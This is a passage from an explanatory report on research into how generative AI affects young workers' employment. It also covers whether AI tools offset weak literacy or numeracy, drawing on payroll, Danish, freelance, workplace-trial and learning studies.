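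Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate jobs in which people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from jobs in which they work through a task with it. For each standard deviation increase in handing over whole tasks, the change in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. More use of Claude to work through tasks was associated with no such decline, and with about 2% higher employment among workers aged 41 to 49.

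Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, found a similar contrast with a different measure. Higher exposure to AI raised employment by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, but had no significant effect where AI can do the task independently. Both studies suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it, and neither found the large general job losses that some forecasts predicted.

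### Interest rates and other explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Some economists therefore think interest rates explain the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI does. In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect employment in general but argue that they do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much in jobs exposed to AI.

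The update supports this. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group more. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 17.9% to 17.8%. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected technology and other office work.

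Controlling for education makes more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9%, and in a second sample it fell from 19% to a statistically insignificant 6%. Something other than AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire from formal education, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

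The timing of the decline is also hard to interpret. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then started to fall back in mid-2020. By November 2022 it was close to its old level. A return to normal would have ended there, but the decline continued for about another 17 points. Remote work could have contributed, since new staff are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with payroll data, the link remained.

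The gap may be smaller nationally than in the payroll data from ADP, whose clients are larger than the average American firm. In a national Census Bureau survey, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by only 2% relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true figure could be zero. The payroll data show a relative fall of 13% over the same period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21% in the survey and 23% in the payrolls. So the decline in these industries is probably real, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

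Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Interest rates look like a weak explanation for most of the gap, but education and remote work are harder to rule out.

### Workers in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found less cause for concern in Danish data. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The current version is titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026).

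Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and job. The researchers then compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect for daily users or for people who said AI saved them a lot of time.

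Chatbots had still changed the work. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied them and offered training, 93% of workers had used one, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 17% of users in workplaces with a policy of this kind had taken on new tasks, such as checking what AI had written. Most people spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* that AI is changing what employers require within occupations rather than replacing jobs.

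The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The number of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which suggests that something other than chatbots caused it.

This is good evidence against the idea that firms hire fewer juniors after they adopt AI, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect at all. Firms that have not adopted AI may also hire less, because they expect to need fewer people or because they lose customers to competitors that use AI. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters cannot detect an effect they share. The Danish records also end in December 2024, while the gap in the American payrolls was still widening in 2026.

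American evidence on firms suggests the opposite. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the paper as finding that fewer people entered junior roles. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it advertises for staff to integrate AI into its operations. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements show which firms use chatbots, and they asked workers instead. The two studies may describe different stages of adoption, because a firm that recruits AI specialists may have gone further than one that only encourages its staff to use a chatbot.

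### Care, building and other work away from a screen

Eloundou and colleagues found almost no exposure in occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, which include many building trades. These occupations had an average β of 0.04, compared with 0.42 for occupations that need no on-the-job training, many of which require a degree. Jobs that need little preparation, such as food preparation work, averaged 0.06.

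In American payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 rose by about 10% in the occupations less exposed to AI. The least exposed fifth consists largely of manual jobs for men and cleaning and healthcare jobs for women. In occupations with few graduates, employment of workers up to the age of 30 fell in the more exposed jobs and grew in the less exposed ones. Young people without a degree have therefore had better prospects in warehouses or hospital wards than at reception desks.

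The evidence on care is less certain than these figures suggest. In the Census Bureau's survey, employment of young people in education, health and public administration grew about 25 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. About half of that difference comes from a change in how the bureau weights its sample, but the rest runs against the general pattern. An ageing population needs more care regardless of AI, and growing hospitals hire administrators as well as porters.

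There is also little sign yet that AI has made manual and care workers' pay rise faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in base pay differed little by age or exposure to AI. If more young people enter manual and care work, that could even hold pay down.

Manual jobs also require literacy and numeracy. An electrician has to read regulations and calculate loads, and a care worker has to follow written instructions and measure doses. In these jobs the two skills support work that AI cannot do by itself, which is a reason to expect them to keep some of their value. But none of the studies of AI compares the earnings of electricians who are good with numbers with the earnings of those who are not.

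### Work with numbers

The freelance studies have little on numerical work. Demirci and colleagues left out accounting because some clients require a professional qualification, and statistical analysis because demand for it was already following a different trend. They put data entry in the comparison group, assuming it was manual work that ChatGPT would hardly affect. That assumption looks doubtful, since Anthropic found that Claude could do much of a data entry keyer's job.

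In Demirci and colleagues' data, the average log number of advertisements fell by 0.49 for writing, 0.24 for data entry, and 0.07 each for audio and video between the periods before and after ChatGPT. The comparison group as a whole fell by 0.127, so writing fell by 0.363 relative to the group, which is the 30% they report (e^−0.363 = 0.70). A rough correction that uses only audio and video as the comparison gives a fall of about 34% for writing and about 16% for data entry.

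By this estimate, clients cut back on data entry about half as much as on writing. The figure is rough because data entry may already have been in decline and involves more copying than reasoning about numbers.

For employees, the Danish study comes closest to comparing numerical and writing work side by side. Its 11 occupations include accountants and financial advisers as well as journalists, legal professionals and marketing staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found that, up to the end of 2024, using AI at work had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to have moved into new occupations, especially IT support and office work. The earnings of those who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', though people who change jobs often do so for better pay.

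The American payroll study lists bookkeeping and auditing clerks among the jobs that are highly exposed to AI and hard to do from home. Young workers in this group did worse than those in less exposed jobs that are also hard to do from home, but the group also includes bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. The main results do not give separate figures for bookkeepers, accountants, data analysts or actuaries.

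None of these studies compares jobs that depend mainly on literacy with jobs that depend mainly on numeracy. Eloundou and colleagues come closest, but they relate the skills to exposure, not to employment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and courses. However, their measure groups mathematics, law and data analysis together, and the link was no longer significant once they accounted for the share of graduates.

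It would be fairly easy to test directly whether jobs that need more reading, writing or mathematics have lost more young workers since 2022 than jobs that need less of that skill but as much of the others. O*NET rates how much of each skill an occupation needs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly employment figures by occupation. The answer might not be precise, since many office jobs that require good writing also require competence with numbers, and there may be too few occupations that need only one of the two.

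## Whether AI tools make up for weak writing or arithmetic

If a chatbot helps a poor writer produce a good report, employers have less reason to pay a good writer more, even if they need as many writers as before. In trials of AI at work, weaker writers have been catching up with stronger ones on short writing tasks. In other kinds of work, stronger workers gain more. There is much less evidence on arithmetic.

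### Writing and customer support

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one of the earliest trials, which used GPT-3.5 in January and February 2023. The researchers paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to complete two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

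People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Those with it took 11 minutes less and scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. With ChatGPT, participants who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points, while those who had done well kept their grades and only saved time. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so about two-thirds of a good writer's usual advantage disappeared.

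The grades evened out largely because the graders were reading ChatGPT's prose. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Most of the others made superficial changes, and people who spent longer editing did not get better grades. Noy and Zhang also had unedited ChatGPT answers graded, and these did as well as the ones participants had worked on. An employer who can get the same text from a chatbot has little reason to pay a writer for it, whether good or bad. But the tasks needed no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so a good writer had little to add. Noy and Zhang expect smaller gains from ChatGPT in real jobs for this reason.

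*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large American software company as it gradually introduced a tool built on GPT-3. The tool suggested replies to customers' messages, which agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as unaided agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

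The tool also made agents' English more fluent, especially outside the United States. PIAAC counts a poor command of the test language as low literacy, so in this respect the tool did make up for a weakness in literacy. But Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured skill by past job performance, so the 30% gain is not an estimate for poor readers.

Trials within one occupation leave out most people with weak basic skills, because employers would not have hired them. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this by recruiting 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 with different amounts of education. Each received an email from an imaginary boss, read several sources about a business problem, and wrote a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

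Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139. Less educated people with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it.

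The task combined reading, interpreting data and writing, so this trial comes closest to testing whether AI makes up for weak basic skills in general, but it used education as a stand-in for skill. All participants had finished high school and took part on a personal computer, so the trial probably missed the adults who struggle most with text.

### When stronger workers gain more

A GPT-4 business adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker small-business owners in Kenya. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the adviser with 640 entrepreneurs. Access to it raised revenues and profits by about 15% for owners who had been doing well and lowered them by nearly 10% for those who had been struggling.

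The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The paper on the trial, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference to which advice the owners chose to follow. Cutting prices, for example, might fill a café that has empty tables and healthy margins but ruin one that barely covers its costs.

Results can differ even within an occupation. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers. They also cite three company trials of a coding assistant, with 4,867 developers in all, in which less experienced developers gained more.

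Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten trials and natural experiments, of which seven found that AI narrowed the gap between workers and three that it widened it. Their explanation is that a job consists of several tasks, and AI may be good at only one of them. In the simplest version of their model, a job has two tasks:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

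Workers hand a task to AI only if it does the task better than they can. Suppose a job has two tasks, writing and judging what to write. In this invented example, the stronger worker has a skill of 4 in writing and 9 in judgement, and the weaker worker has 1 in writing and 4 in judgement. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at writing.

| AI's skill at writing | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
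|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits. Once AI writes better than either worker, both use it, and the difference in output grows again because the stronger worker has better judgement to combine with the better writing. Benzell and Myers stress that inequality can fall and then rise in this way. But inequality rises again only if it is measured as the difference in output. The ratio of the two workers' outputs drops from 3 to 1.5 and stays there. Returns to skill depend on the ratio, so if pay followed output, the return to skill would fall and not recover.

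AI can instead widen the gap in output between two workers if the more productive one is the worse writer. Suppose one worker has a skill of 1 in writing and 9 in judgement and an output of 3, while a colleague has 4 in writing and 1 in judgement and an output of 2. AI with a writing skill of 4 raises the first worker's output to 6 and leaves the colleague's at 2. Literacy and numeracy usually go together in the population, which makes the gap more likely to narrow when AI takes over one of them. Benzell and Myers point out that this correlation can reverse inside a firm, where people may hold the same job because a strength in one area offsets a weakness in another.

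The model also assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are. The struggling Kenyan owners evidently did not, and neither did some management consultants in a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the weaker consultants improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%, according to Cruces and colleagues. The weakest gain most where AI is reliable, because people can copy its answer, but where it is unreliable the gain depends on being able to reject a bad answer.

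These trials measured output, and their implications for pay are disputed. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, describes a model by Althoff and Reichardt in which AI makes tasks simpler and the wages of lower-skilled workers rise fastest. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, argues that AI might still benefit senior and skilled workers more, since firms that adopt it have cut junior employment. Even if AI makes a weak writer as productive as a strong one, the weak writer does not gain if the employer no longer needs either of them.

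### Getting hired

Writing also affects who gets a job, because employers usually read an application before they meet the applicant. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) tested the effect of better writing among 480,948 people who joined an online labour platform in June and July 2021. Half of them had software check the profile that served as their CV. It underlined mistakes in spelling, grammar and style and suggested corrections, but it was not generative AI.

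Spelling improved most among the worst spellers and not at all among the better half. Jobseekers with the software were 8% more likely to find work in their first month, but the absolute gain was small, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, because few newcomers found any work.

Employers may have preferred the better-written profiles because clear writing makes it easier to see what an applicant can do, or because they treat good writing as a sign of ability. If the second explanation were right, the software would have misled employers, and they should have been disappointed later. But they gave almost the same average rating to workers who had the software (8.84 on a ten-point scale) as to those who did not (8.835). Van Inwegen and colleagues therefore favour the first explanation.

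The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the extra hires made up only about 7% of all hires among people with the software. If employers had rated them one point lower than the rest, the average would have dropped by 0.07, within the margin of error of 0.10. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a difference much smaller than one point, but that seems optimistic.

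Cover letters are more likely to work as signals because tailoring one to a particular job takes effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tailored letter raises a freelance programmer's chance of being hired, and that this is worth $10 to him. A capable programmer quickly sees what the job requires and spends $6 worth of time on the letter. A weaker one would need $14 worth, so he sends a standard letter. An employer who receives a tailored letter can infer that the sender is probably capable, even if the job involves no writing.

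Now a chatbot cuts the cost of a tailored letter to 50 cents for both applicants. They each send one, so the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart. Employers stop favouring tailored letters, and the capable programmer loses a way to show her ability.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this pattern in *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with bids of between $30 and $250. Workers who sent tailored proposals also put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. Once the models were in wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

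Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more and, without a convincing letter, could not justify the price.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it introduced a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. It made letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously tailored theirs least. The link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer then fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. People who still wrote good letters themselves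 lost some of their advantage because others had stopped writing their own.

Employers turned to workers' records on the platform instead, and the link between reputation scores and replies grew by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

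Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, whereas the simulation predicted that both would fall. The simulation removes the signal completely, but the tool wrote only about 17% of the letters during the study period, which ended five months after the tool's launch. The actual effect may have been too small to detect, or it may take longer to appear.

Careful writing still had some value. Among letters written with the tool, one standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, against an average chance of about 0.44%. People who had written better letters before the tool arrived also edited more. They may have been stronger applicants in other ways, but fixed differences in ability can't explain the result because it compares applications by the same worker.

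### Practising arithmetic with AI

Few comparable trials cover work with numbers. Of the ten studies that Benzell and Myers list, only one, on investment analysis, is mainly numerical, and the stronger analysts gained more from AI. Investment analysis involves much more than basic arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI would help a shop assistant who struggles with percentages.

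Most of the evidence comes from people solving set problems. AI can make up for weak arithmetic almost completely on these, since it nearly always has the right answer, so researchers have looked at what people can do without it afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school students had access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. PsyPost reports that the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students had an ordinary chatbot, and others had a version with instructions designed to protect their learning.

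During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor version than with no AI. But students who had used the ordinary chatbot had relied on it too heavily, and when they later worked without AI, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The tutor version largely avoided this harm. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they might not realise they needed more practice.

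Adults may be affected too, in reading as well as arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some American adults GPT-5 for a series of problems, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. In a reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%. The loss looks greater in reading, but only 168 people took that test, and the margins of error overlap.

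A session lasted about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough for an adult to forget how to add fractions. Some participants stopped trying. In the reading test, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others. Nobody lost money by skipping. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the larger fractions experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers lowered their scores.

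Other studies fit this pattern. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised maths. Those given hints written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with under 2% for those given no help. When the customer-support agents' tool broke down, they still worked faster than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. In Argentina, less educated people who had used AI scored slightly higher (0.171 standard deviations) than the control group in a follow-up without it. Scores were much higher among those who had both used AI intensively and worked hard on the task themselves.

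### Checking what AI produces

A tool that is sometimes wrong makes up for a weakness only as far as the user can catch its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk with weak numeracy makes 20 errors in 100 calculations and a numerate colleague makes 5. Both then use an AI tool that makes 5 errors in the same 100. The clerk catches one and submits 4 wrong answers, while the colleague catches four and submits 1. The gap shrinks from 15 errors to 3, but the clerk still submits four times as many. The penalty for weak numeracy nearly disappears if each error takes little time or money to correct, but much of it remains if one error can lose a customer.

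People often fail to notice wrong figures. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it displayed 60 instead of 52, and only 21% of the students who used it on that problem checked or corrected the answer. For 6,766 divided by 12, it displayed 648 instead of about 564, and only 7% did so.

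Students could have caught that error without doing the exact division, because 12 times 600 is 7,200, which is more than 6,766, so the answer has to be below 600. Students with higher numeracy were more likely to react, and each extra correct answer on a 28-question numeracy test raised the odds by about 22%. In later studies, LaCour and colleagues made the errors much larger and offered a reward for good performance. The reward improved the students' accuracy but did not make them more suspicious. Problems about familiar situations did help, perhaps because an absurd restaurant tip is easier to notice than an absurd number without context.

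Checking text can require more of the skill that the user lacks than checking arithmetic does. Suppose a tenant who reads poorly asks a chatbot to summarise a letter from her landlord. The summary gives the new rent and the date it starts but omits the deadline for objecting. Nothing in it is false, so she can find the omission only by reading the letter, which she wanted to avoid. A user can check a calculation with a rough estimate, which is much easier than calculating exactly, but there is no equally quick way to find what a summary has left out.

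AI's fluent writing can also make a wrong answer seem trustworthy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) suggests that clear, confident AI answers can seem more useful than they are, and that less experienced workers may take longer to find and correct errors.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those who were good at questioning the model and at sifting and checking its answers gained a great deal, while others gained little or even did worse. Neither academic grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gains. But the participants stood in for early-career office workers, and few are likely to have had trouble reading the model's answers, so the result does not show that basic literacy is unnecessary.

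Studies of AI use seldom test people's literacy or numeracy, so it is unclear whether adults with low skills use these tools less than others. AEI, an American think tank, reports on a survey of 81,000 Claude users in which people at both ends of the pay scale described the largest gains. Low-paid workers often said that AI let them take on tasks they could not do before. Because the survey covered only Claude users, it may have missed many of the weakest readers.

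The evidence is better on how well people use the tools. The chat logs from Argentina show that less educated participants got substantial help from AI, but more educated ones wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better. Similarly, students with weak numeracy used the rigged calculator about as often as the others, but were less likely to notice when it was wrong.
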